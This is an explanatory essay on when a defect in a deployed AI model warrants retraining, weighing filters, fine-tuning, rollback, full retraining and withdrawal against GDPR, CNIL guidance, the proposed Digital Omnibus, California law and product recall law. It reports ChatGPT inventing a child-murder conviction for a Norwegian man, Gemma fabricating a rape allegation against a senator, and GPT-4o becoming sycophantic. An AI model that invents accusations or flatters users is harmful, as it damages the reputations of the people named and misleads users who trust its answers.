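# When a defect found in a deployed AI model justifies retraining it

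## What a defect in a trained model is and how it can be repaired

A deployed model is a trained AI model used by people outside its developer's research staff. It has a defect when it has learned harmful behaviour or content, whether or not anyone broke a law in training it. Testing before release misses some defects. A developer that discovers one later can train a new model from scratch, adjust the existing one with further training, screen its output, or tell users about the problem. These options differ greatly in cost, and the most expensive does not always work best. Whether a developer should replace a working model depends on how serious the defect is and how inadequate the cheaper remedies are.

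Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years. ChatGPT had invented the crime but got his home town and the number of his sons right. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. In July 2026 a US court also ruled that Google must defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had generated, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

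### How developers make a model, and where a defect can enter

ChatGPT is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that are set during training and store what the model has learned. Engineers don't write the weights by hand, and nobody can open the file and find a line about Holmen.

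The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct output more likely. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which is fluent and has broad knowledge but is not suited to any particular task.

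Next, developers fine-tune the base model on a comparatively small set of examples. They train it on demonstrations of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own answers and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a model's general abilities come from pretraining, and training on demonstrations shapes how the model responds more than what it can do. Finally, developers turn the model into a product by adding standing instructions that accompany every conversation, filters that block certain requests or outputs, and tools such as web search.

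A defect can enter at any of these points. The collected text may contain a libel or a private medical record. Pretraining favours plausible text whether or not it is true, so a model can respond to a question about an obscure person with a fluent but made-up answer. Fine-tuning may strengthen this habit if the developer scores confident answers above admissions of ignorance. A badly worded instruction or a missing filter also does harm, but these defects are outside the model's weights, so the developer can correct them without any training.

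A developer does not always have to restart training from the beginning, because each stage builds on the one before. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of openly released language models, describes each stage as starting from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that the previous stage produced. Some of these models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then trained on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen text, and finally fine-tuned. A developer that has kept the checkpoints can return to any of them. For ordinary maintenance, developers typically keep large models current through continual fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts, without repeating pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

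### Three kinds of defect

What counts as a repair depends on the defect. A model may hold unlawful or private data in its weights, have a harmful tendency, or have an ability that is dangerous if misused.

Suppose that a newspaper had once printed a libel about Holmen and that ChatGPT had repeated it. The defect would then be a piece of training data, an article the developer could identify. Repairing such a defect calls for machine unlearning, which *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines by comparison with a model never trained on the offending data. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield many slightly different models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution of models as training afresh on D without F. It is approximate if the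 distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. Full retraining on the remaining data meets the exact standard by definition, so researchers often call it the gold standard.

In the real case, noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no basis for the murder story, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. The model most likely combined patterns from many genuine crime reports, though this is a guess. If it is right, there is no article to delete. The defect is a tendency to invent stories about people, and deleting data does little to fix that. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can remove discrete items from a dataset before training, but not a pattern that a model has drawn from many items at once. In their example,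 a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce images that resemble him. By the same reasoning, a developer could remove every mention of Holmen from the data, fully retrain the model, and find that it still makes up a past for him. Full retraining fixes a tendency only if the developer has found a cause in the data or the method and changed it.

A tendency also has no natural boundary. Someone must decide whether the chatbot should decline every question about a private person or only questions about crime, and whether it may repeat a conviction that a court has recorded. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about bomb-making, where a developer must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or relevant chemistry as well. These decisions have to be written into a policy before anyone can judge whether the repair has worked.

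Dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing a pathogen or writing malicious code, are also hard to fix, because a model may learn them from a large amount of unobjectionable material and can keep them after it stops giving any particular answer. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that its developer had no right to use. If the model later refuses the questions in that dataset but still solves hard problems of the same type, the data may well still be influencing it. In Holmen's case, the ability is writing a convincing news report, which is harmless in itself and which many users want. Removing an ability can therefore destroy much that is useful, but if the developer only suppresses it, a determined user may be able to recover it.

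How a developer can prove a repair therefore depends on the kind of defect. For unlawful data the developer has to check the weights, for a tendency the outputs over a wide range of questions, and for an ability what a skilled adversary can extract. Some defects do not fit neatly into one kind. The murders attributed to Holmen were invented, but his home town and family details were true and were personal data. noyb argues that suppression is not enough under data protection law. Its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli, whom Irish Legal News quotes in *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, says that companies cannot hide false information from users while still processing it internally, which would mean that even a perfect filter leaves a company in breach.

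### The remedies, from lightest to heaviest

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, gives an early list of responses to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release, adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. The list has five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. Filters and corrective fine-tuning both fall under capabilities. The list does not include training a replacement from scratch, because the framework is mainly about controlling access quickly. It does distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause and may require changes to the model. A developer may need both, on different timescales.

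The remedies below are in rough order of burden, starting with disclosure. ChatGPT carried a notice that it "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information, but noyb considered this insufficient, as Silicon UK reported in *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. A notice informs readers but doesn't change the model or its output. A general warning also does little to protect Holmen, because someone who reads that he killed his children still doesn't learn that this particular answer is false. A developer could make a more specific disclosure by telling the affected person or an authority what the model had produced.

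Changed instructions act on the model's input. The developer might add a standing rule against attributing crimes to private people without a source, or supply the model with search results to work from. OpenAI added search, though not necessarily because of Holmen's case. It told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search and better accuracy. noyb accepted that the new version might be less likely to repeat the story. This remedy can leave the model's weights and its tendency to make the error unchanged, so the error may reappear when a search finds nothing or the model does not follow the rule.

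A filter works outside the model, on requests or finished answers. According to Irish Legal News, noyb said OpenAI had previously told the group that it could not correct or erase false information but could block data on certain prompts. Such a block might protect Holmen quickly, but it would also stop accurate answers about him, and perhaps about anyone who shares his name. It would not protect the next private citizen whom the model falsely accuses of a crime.

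In a rollback, the developer puts an earlier version of the model back into service. OpenAI did this in 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning prone to flattery and agreement. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) reports that the company also added tests for that defect. A rollback removes everything the update introduced, including improvements, and keeps every defect the older version had. It suits a defect with a recent and known beginning. A tendency to invent facts about obscure people, for example, probably predates the last update, so undoing that update would not remove it.

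Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order it along with deletion of the defamatory output. Many methods called unlearning are in practice fine-tuning of this sort. Yoon and colleagues distinguish methods that, in this case, would lower the probability of the murder story, scramble the model's internal response to Holmen's name, overwrite the story with a correct statement, or train the model to reply that it does not know. All of them change the output, but none guarantees a model like one that had never seen the relevant data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that true removal often requires changing all the weights, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. Suppressed material can often return when a question is rephrased or the model is trained a little further.

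Retraining from an earlier checkpoint discards everything the model learned after that checkpoint and repeats the later stages of training with corrected data or scoring. It keeps the results of expensive pretraining, including any defect that pretraining introduced. It would help in Holmen's case if fine-tuning had taught the model to guess when it should have admitted ignorance. Bogen and colleagues also describe ways to organise training in advance so that a developer can exclude chosen data by repeating only part of the training, with the same guarantee as starting over. Those methods work for identifiable training data but not for patterns spread through the model.

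Full retraining means training a new model from the beginning, which replaces every weight. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) uses "retraining" for a much smaller undertaking, updating a trained model on newer or additional data. Full retraining is the surest way to exclude a known item of data, but the new model will again learn whatever the corrected data and method still teach. It may also acquire defects that the old one lacked, so the developer has to repeat its tests. Full retraining also costs far more than repairing the existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

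Withdrawal stops further supply of a model and removes its benefits along with its harms. It is the most disruptive remedy for users, though a developer can carry it out in hours. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on them. People who already have copies of a model's weights can keep using it after withdrawal. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports that in 2025 Google removed its model Gemma from AI Studio, its platform for working with models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had fabricated a rape allegation against her. Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), a release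 from her office, she said more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. A recall would have to reach those copies, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on them.

### The proportionality test

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering and a high one for intense responses such as shutdown. The advice is sensible but does not specify those thresholds. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections, unlearning and the forced deletion of models among the field's unsolved technical problems.

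Lawyers have a more developed tool for matching a measure to its purpose. A proportionality test proceeds in three steps:

1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it actually advances the aim.
2. It must be necessary, meaning that no gentler measure would achieve the aim as well.
3. It must not be excessive, meaning that its burdens must not outweigh what it achieves, even if nothing gentler would do.

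Full retraining can fail at any of the three steps. If nobody knows why the model generated the story about Holmen, a new model trained in the same way may generate another, so retraining is not a suitable measure. If search and some fine-tuning would prevent false accusations equally well, retraining is unnecessary. If only retraining would work, the third step still requires comparing the harm to Holmen and others like him with the burden on the developer and on everyone who relies on the model.

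The choice of repair depends largely on how the aim is stated before the test begins. If the aim is to keep this story from ever appearing again, a filter may be enough. If it is to stop the model from attributing invented crimes to anyone, a filter on one name is inadequate. If it is to remove unlawful personal data from the weights, only methods that change the weights can pass the first step.

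No general statute appears to specify when developers must retrain a defective model. Afdideh and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, a "substantial modification" can change a system's legal classification, but the Act contains no technical definition that separates fine-tuning from other changes. The European Commission's guidelines add a threshold of one third of the computation used in training. These provisions cover the consequences of modifying a model, but not when a defect obliges anyone to modify it. An answer therefore has to come from tests that lawmakers and courts devised for other purposes: the limits that data protection law places on disproportionate effort, the rules for recalling unsafe products, and the duty in tort to repair a danger or warn of it.

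## Data protection law on disproportionate effort

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model when its training data or weights hold personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. This is usually the model's developer, but a company that builds a product on somebody else's model can also be a controller. The GDPR also applies in Norway, through the European Economic Area, so noyb could rely on it in Holmen's case.

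The GDPR's duty to erase personal data has no exception for disproportionate effort. The regulation excuses controllers on that ground only from some duties to inform people. A developer asked to erase someone from a model is still likely to object that retraining would cost too much. Cost does affect whether the developer must retrain, because regulators weigh it when they decide what a person can demand and what to order.

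### Where the GDPR mentions effort and cost

The words "disproportionate effort" appear in three articles. Some others refer more loosely to reasonable steps, technology or cost.

| Article | Duty of the controller | Limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 14(5)(b) | Tell people that it has obtained their data from another source | Impossibility or disproportionate effort; it must then protect them in other ways, such as publishing the information |
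| 19 | Tell each recipient of the data about a correction or erasure | Impossibility or disproportionate effort |
| 34(3)(c) | Tell people individually about a high-risk data breach | Disproportionate effort; it must then make a public announcement |
| 17(2) | Tell other controllers that a person wants published data erased | Reasonable steps, given available technology and cost |
| 25(1) | Build data protection into the design of its processing | State of the art and cost, considered along with the risks to people |
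| 5(1)(d) | Erase or correct inaccurate data | "Every reasonable step" |
| 16 | Correct inaccurate data at a person's request | None for effort or cost |
| 17(1) | Erase data at a person's request | None for effort or cost |

Article 17(1) lists six grounds for erasure. A person who wants their data removed from a model will usually argue that they objected to the processing or that the developer processed the data unlawfully. The exceptions in Article 17(3) include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair, but not expense. The drafters wrote a cost limit into Article 17(2), so they are unlikely to have left one out of Article 17(1) by accident.

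Article 19 matters for models because a developer often supplies the same weights to many companies. A developer that erases a person's data may have to notify the companies that deploy the model, unless doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This exception applies only to the notice, so a developer cannot use it to avoid erasing the data.

The cost limit in Article 25 is similarly narrow. It helps determine how much a developer must invest in safeguards when planning and running a model. A developer might use it to argue that training a model in a way that makes later removal easy was too expensive, but it does not cancel a valid erasure request.

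### How cost enters the question of retraining

The right to erasure reaches the weights only if they hold personal data. Under *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, a model is anonymous if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data by querying it, using all the means reasonably likely to be used. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends partly on its cost to the person trying to extract the data, rather than to the developer. A developer with an anonymous model has nothing in the weights to erase, but may still have to erase the training data.

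Even when a model holds personal data, the developer may be unable to tell which of its contents concern a particular person. Article 11 of the GDPR relieves a controller of some duties if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless that person supplies further information that makes identification possible. Developers can often make this argument because the influence of any one document is spread over many of the model's weights.

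Developers have more room to refuse objections. They often justify training by their "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. Under Article 21, a person may object on grounds relating to his or her situation, and the controller must then stop processing the person's data unless it has compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. A developer can cite the cost of retraining when these interests are weighed. If the developer's grounds prevail, the objection no longer supports a claim to erasure.

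This argument is weaker for data that the developer processed unlawfully. Article 17(1)(d) makes unlawful processing a separate ground for erasure and does not call for a balancing of interests. The developer then has to rely on general principles. Under Recital 4, part of the GDPR's preamble, data protection must be balanced against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, in line with proportionality. That supports taking cost into account, but it is a weak basis for refusing a right that the operative text grants without a cost exception.

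A regulator's position is easier because it can choose a measured response to a breach without deciding that the duty to erase has an unstated exception.

### The EDPB's order of measures

The EDPB addresses that choice in paragraphs 113 to 116 of its opinion, which concern models whose developers had no legal basis for processing the training data. National authorities have discretion over which measures to impose, but the measures must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. An authority may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate on the facts.

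Retraining is one measure a developer could take to remedy the original breach. According to the EDPB, an authority may take such measures into account when it assesses whether a harsher one is proportionate. A developer that can retrain without the unlawful data can therefore argue against an order to destroy its model, because a milder measure would achieve the aim. A developer that says it cannot retrain loses that argument and must instead show that deletion would be excessive even though no milder measure would work.

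The difference between the two outcomes may be smaller than it looks, because even after full retraining, the developer has to stop using the old model to end the breach. It does gain time to prepare a replacement, perhaps with filters in place meanwhile, but the opinion gives no timetable.

When judging proportionality, an authority may consider factors including the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and the volume of personal data involved. The EDPB attaches no weights to these factors, and they can conflict. For example, a model that reveals one patient's diagnosis involves very little data but a serious risk. Because feasibility is only one factor, a high retraining cost cannot by itself determine whether retraining is proportionate.

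An authority can order erasure on its own initiative. National law may be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of the Italian data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules. A developer can avoid these consequences for future use of the model by making it truly anonymous, but the EDPB warns that claiming the model is anonymous is not enough.

All of this concerns unlawful training data. The opinion has no similar list of measures for a harmful tendency in a model, such as making up crimes.

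### The French regulator's two-sided test

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, separates individuals' requests about a training dataset from requests about the model in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026). A developer can often correct the dataset without changing a model already trained on it, and the CNIL recommends that developers tell people plainly which of the two they have changed.

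When a request concerns the model, the CNIL weighs the person's interests against the developer's freedom to conduct a business. It considers how sensitive the data are and the risk to the person if the model reproduces or discloses them. The guidance specifically includes harm from invented statements, such as a false attribution of criminal conduct or a claim that a living person has died. How far a request infringes the developer's freedom depends on whether compliance is practical and on the computing, staff, money and environmental burden involved, particularly if it would mean retraining.

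In one example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that draws on many public sources and accurately informs users about the functions of certain public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, and the developer may in principle refuse the request. In another example, a developer has trained a model for insurance companies on real cases, and a claimant discovers that certain questions bring out details of the financial settlement of his claim. The developer must in principle propose a solution.

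The insurance developer had left the model non-anonymous because anonymity would have weakened its performance, and the claimant had not objected to being in the training data, but neither fact defeats his request. The CNIL requires "solutions" but does not say that the developer must retrain, so a filter could be enough if it works.

The guidance describes retraining as the most effective remedy, because it can erase or correct data inside the model. The developer changes the dataset and then trains the model on the result. It may retrain periodically and deal with many requests in one run. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request. It may extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person. If it cannot retrain in that time, it can use filters until the next training run. After retraining, it must supply the updated model to its users and,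 if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version.

Retraining once for many requests divides the cost among them. If a training run costs $200 million and 10,000 people have valid requests pending, the cost per request is $20,000, which is still large but no longer absurd. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the only extra cost is finding and correcting the data. A regulator could therefore reasonably decide that demanding immediate retraining for one person would be disproportionate, but that demanding that the next model leave out that person's data would not.

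When retraining is disproportionate, temporarily or permanently, the CNIL recommends other measures, especially filters on the system's output. The developer must show that these measures are effective and that users cannot circumvent them. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained. If a blacklist is unavoidable, the developer must keep it secure and check whether it exposes the people on it. A chatbot that behaves oddly only when asked about certain names may help an attacker work out who was in the training data or who objected.

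Read literally, the standard of proof requires that nobody can circumvent a filter, and experiments suggest that most filters would fail to meet it. A regulator would probably have to consider how much effort circumvention takes and what a successful attacker would learn. The CNIL also warns that developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse if unlearning and identification techniques improve.

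The guidance is one authority's reading of the GDPR and does not bind courts or authorities elsewhere. It treats the right to erasure as essentially a consequence of the right to object, which makes it seem natural to balance the two sides' interests. That fits many requests about models, but it leaves out unlawful processing, which is a separate ground for erasure. A developer that trained on data it had no right to use should not expect the balancing test to protect it as well as a developer that used data lawfully.

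### Applying the test to a false accusation

The risk of harm to Holmen weighs strongly in his favour under the test. A neighbour or employer who recognised the true details in ChatGPT's story might believe the rest. The CNIL's example of wrongly attributed criminal conduct covers this kind of harm.

Before choosing a remedy, the developer would have to find out whether the model itself produced the false statement or a connected search tool or database supplied it. The CNIL suggests asking the person for the prompts that led to the statement and running a prepared set of further queries. If the statement came from a database, correcting the entry may be enough. In Holmen's case, the model probably fabricated the accusation.

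The CNIL ranks retraining first because the new model is trained on a corrected dataset, but this dataset probably contains nothing to correct. That weakens the case for retraining more than the cost does. Full retraining for Holmen alone would therefore fail on suitability, unless the developer also found and changed whatever made the model guess.

The developer still has to act. It could block the accusation at once and then adopt a general rule against attributing crimes to private people without a reliable source. Because testing only Holmen's name would prove little, the developer should also try misspellings, other languages, and questions that describe a father from his town without naming him. If the accusation persisted, the case for changing the weights through fine-tuning would be stronger, and the developer should correct the underlying tendency in its next model.

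This outcome conflicts with noyb's view that suppressing false information is not enough. The text of Articles 16 and 17(1) supports noyb, since neither mentions filters or cost. The CNIL's approach is easier to apply when nobody can locate the record that needs correcting in the model. It also protects Holmen sooner than an order to retrain would, but it leaves him dependent on a filter that the developer must maintain for as long as the model is in use.

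### The proposed rule for sensitive data left in a model

The European Commission has proposed adding such a compromise to the GDPR for "special categories" of personal data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing this data unless an exception applies. A developer that collects text from the web will almost inevitably collect some of it. If a patient's diagnosis ends up in the weights by accident, the developer may have no exception that applies.

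On 20 November 2025 the Commission sent member state governments its proposal for a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The proposal would add an exception for developing and operating AI, Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in a new Article 9(5). Under the text quoted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, and remove any they identified in a dataset or a model. If removal required "disproportionate effort", a developer could keep the data, provided that it effectively prevented them from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to third parties.

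This would extend the excuse of disproportionate effort from duties to inform to a duty to remove. The Commission's explanatory recital, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, gives a model that would need "re-engineering" as the leading example of disproportionate effort. "Re-engineering" has no obvious technical meaning. If it includes full retraining, the developer of a large model could nearly always choose to block the data rather than remove it. If it means only redesigning the model, the developer might still have to do a routine retraining run on cleaned data.

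The member states tightened the wording in a compromise text of 21 May 2026. That text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would limit the exception to "incidental and residual" sensitive data, which the developer did not need and had tried to avoid. The exception would not cover sensitive data that users type into a deployed model. The developer would have to "erase" the data it found, unless erasure was impossible or required "manifestly disproportionate effort". It would also have to test its protective measures regularly and document the results throughout the life of the system.

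The condition about outputs may cover more than what a model states outright. A filter can stop a model from stating that someone has a disease, but it may not stop the model from using what it has learned about the disease to advise an insurer against covering that person, without giving the reason. The model has then arguably used the data to produce an output, even though the data never appear in it. A developer relying on the clause might need to test what the model infers and recommends as well as what it repeats.

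The proposal is not yet law. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, confirmed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, and that the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. Talks between the institutions can then begin, and the wording may change again.

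According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a summary of the Council's final version by the German news site KIberblick, companies must delete sensitive data they find. If that is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. The summary mentions impossibility but not disproportionate effort. The difference matters for retraining, which is expensive but rarely impossible. If the effort ground from the May text has survived, cost can justify blocking the data instead of deleting it. If only impossibility counts, a developer that has kept its training data would find it much harder to refuse to retrain.

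The clause would make little difference to Holmen in any version. Unlike a false claim about his health, an accusation of murder does not fall within the special categories of data in Article 9, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions and offences separately in Article 10. His request would still be subject to the general rules on correction and erasure.

### The incentive to make removal difficult

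Several critics fear that the AI provisions would weaken existing rights. In *AI* (2026), noyb said the Council's vote created "massive loopholes for AI". The digital rights network EDRi (2026) had warned that a related clause expressly linking AI training to legitimate interests could make the right to object ineffective. In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March 2026, Latvia complained that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

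A more specific problem is that the clause on residual data can place a heavier duty on a developer that prepared for removal than on one that did not. Two developers might find the same patient's diagnosis in their models. One has paid to index its training data and to organise training so that it can repeat only part of it, as in the methods that Bogen and colleagues describe. It must erase the diagnosis because it can do so at moderate cost. The other did not spend that money and would have to train again from the beginning, so it can plead disproportionate effort and install a filter. This difference gives other developers a reason not to prepare.

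Defenders of the exception can reply that it is available only to developers who have first taken effective measures to avoid sensitive data. The May draft also requires the effort to be manifestly disproportionate and the developer to keep evidence that its protections work. Article 25 separately requires data protection by design. Defenders can also argue that, without the exception, a developer that had screened its data carefully might have to abandon a useful model because a few traces of sensitive data remained.

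The reply answers only the part of the objection that concerns developers who collect data carelessly. A developer can screen its data carefully and still build a model from which it cannot remove anything. Article 25 might cover that case, but it also lets the developer cite the cost of implementation. Similarly, under the CNIL's guidance, a developer that cannot identify the people in its dataset need not keep the dataset just to answer their requests, even though it cannot retrain on corrected data without the dataset.

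*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI*, published in June 2026 by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), recommends treating the sequence in Article 9(5), which it calls "avoid–remove–protect", as an obligation over the whole life of a model. On one reading, a developer that installed a filter this year would have to reconsider at the next training run whether it could remove the data. That would make the excuse temporary, much as the CNIL does. A developer could still design the next model in the same way, unless regulators also counted the capacity to remove data among the measures a developer must take in advance.

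Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objects that the Council was trimming the reform and giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had made it necessary. He has a point about uncertainty, because "manifestly disproportionate" invites dispute over every large model. But a precise cost threshold would also have defects. The same sum is a heavier burden for a start-up than for a leading laboratory, and a threshold that ignored the harm to the person would no longer test proportionality.

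### California's deletion right

The California Consumer Privacy Act also uses the phrase "disproportionate effort", much as Article 19 of the GDPR does, to limit the duty to notify others of a deletion. When a consumer makes a valid deletion request, a business must delete the information from its own records and tell its service providers to do the same. It must also notify third parties to whom it has sold or shared the information, unless that is impossible or involves disproportionate effort.

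The right itself is narrower. It covers information a business collected from the consumer, which would include conversations with a chatbot but generally not an article a developer copied from the web. The Act also excludes much publicly available information, and it allows a business to keep data for listed purposes such as security and repairing errors. A Californian in Holmen's position would do better to use the separate right to correct inaccurate information, which requires the business to use "commercially reasonable efforts".

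An amendment in force since January 2025 makes clear that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, so a developer cannot assume that its duties end with the training files. The amendment does not specify how to delete information from weights, and it does not mention retraining. One possible response is to block certain prompts, an approach OpenAI described to noyb. For a privacy team, such a block is quick to install and easy to record as a response, whereas changing the weights requires engineers, tests and perhaps a new release.

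California's regulations define disproportionate effort more exactly than the GDPR does. Effort is disproportionate when the time or resources needed to respond to a request significantly outweigh the reasonably foreseeable impact on the consumer of not responding, given factors such as the business's size and technical limitations. A business that has failed to set up adequate procedures for handling requests cannot claim disproportionate effort. A similar rule for model design in the Digital Omnibus would prevent developers from making this claim if they had made no provision for removing data.

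## Product recall law on choosing a remedy

Recall law starts from the danger a product poses to everyone exposed to it, whereas data protection law usually starts from one person's request. Recall law also treats whether a risk requires action and which remedy is enough as separate decisions, which people arguing about retraining tend to merge. Once a risk requires action, a manufacturer can cite cost when choosing among remedies, but generally not as a reason to do nothing.

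Under recall law, the expense of retraining would be a reason to look for a cheaper repair that works, but not a reason to leave users with the defect. If no such repair existed, the manufacturer would have to replace the product, refund its price or stop supplying it.

### The US rule for vehicles

In the United States, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. The statute defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must notify owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a defect exists when a significant number of failures occur in normal operation. The court defined "significant"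 as more than a trivial number, so NHTSA does not have to show that most of the vehicles will fail.

A manufacturer that acknowledges a defect but considers it harmless can apply to NHTSA for an exemption. The agency grants one if it decides, after inviting public comment, that the defect is inconsequential to safety. The cost of the repair is not grounds for an exemption. Manufacturers mostly use this procedure for breaches of technical standards, such as a misprinted label.

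Under section 30120 of title 49 of the US Code, published on govinfo, a vehicle manufacturer must remedy a defect without charge when the owner brings the vehicle in. According to PolicyRisk's *§30120 Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, the manufacturer can repair the car, replace it with the same or a similar one, or refund the price less an allowance for wear. The manufacturer chooses, and it almost always chooses repair. Under the neighbouring section on govinfo, it must also send owners a notice with a clear description of the defect, an evaluation of the risk and the steps for getting the free remedy. The manufacturer must therefore disclose the defect as well as remedy it. A standing notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" would not meet a duty of this kind.

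Under subsection (c), reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30120*, a manufacturer that chooses to repair a vehicle but fails to do so adequately within a reasonable time must instead replace it or refund the price. Failure to repair the vehicle adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in is prima facie evidence that the manufacturer took too long. NHTSA can also hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has met its duties and order it to take specified action.

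Applied to a model, this rule would let a developer try a filter or fine-tuning first, but would require a more extensive remedy if the defect persisted. Full retraining is the closest equivalent to replacement. The comparison is imperfect because a replacement car normally comes from a design without the fault, while a retrained model may come from one that still has it.

### The European consumer's choice of remedy

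The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives consumers more say. Under Article 37, a business responsible for a safety recall must offer an effective, timely and free remedy. It must normally let the consumer choose between at least two of these: repair, replacement with a safe product of the same type and at least the same value and quality, and a refund of at least the price paid.

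The business may offer only one remedy if the others are impossible or would impose disproportionate costs compared with the one it proposes. Whether the costs are disproportionate depends on all the circumstances, including whether the consumer could have the alternative without significant inconvenience. The consumer is always entitled to a refund if the business does not complete a repair or replacement within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience.

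Under Article 37, cost can only reduce the number of remedies a company must offer, and the one that remains must still be effective. Cost has a larger role in the European proposal on sensitive data, where disproportionate effort could excuse a developer entirely from removing the data. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 talking toys at €40 each and finds that the model inside gives children dangerous advice. A software filter would cost €50,000, a retrained model €5 million and refunds €4 million. If the filter reliably stops the advice, the company has a good argument for offering only that. If children can still get the advice by rephrasing a question, the filter is not an effective remedy, even though it costs the least.

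The regulation would do little for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because it protects health and safety rather than reputation. He was also the subject of ChatGPT's story, not a consumer returning a dangerous purchase. It is also debatable whether a chatbot supplied only as an online service is an "item" and therefore a product under the regulation. Even if it is, the right to a refund puts no pressure on a developer whose users paid nothing.

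### Corrections and planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two ways of dealing with a defective medical device, either of which can be a recall. In a correction, the manufacturer repairs, modifies, relabels or inspects the device without moving it from where people use it. In a removal, the manufacturer takes the device elsewhere to do this. The manufacturer must report either to the FDA within ten working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health.

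Whether a recall is a correction or a removal depends on where the work happens, not on how much of the product changes. A small filter for a hospital's X-ray software and a completely retrained model would both be corrections if the manufacturer installed them on site. The FDA separately grades recalls by danger. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and class III covers those unlikely to harm anyone. The class does not determine the remedy, so a class I recall can end with a simple software update, and a class III recall can involve shipping every device back to the factory.

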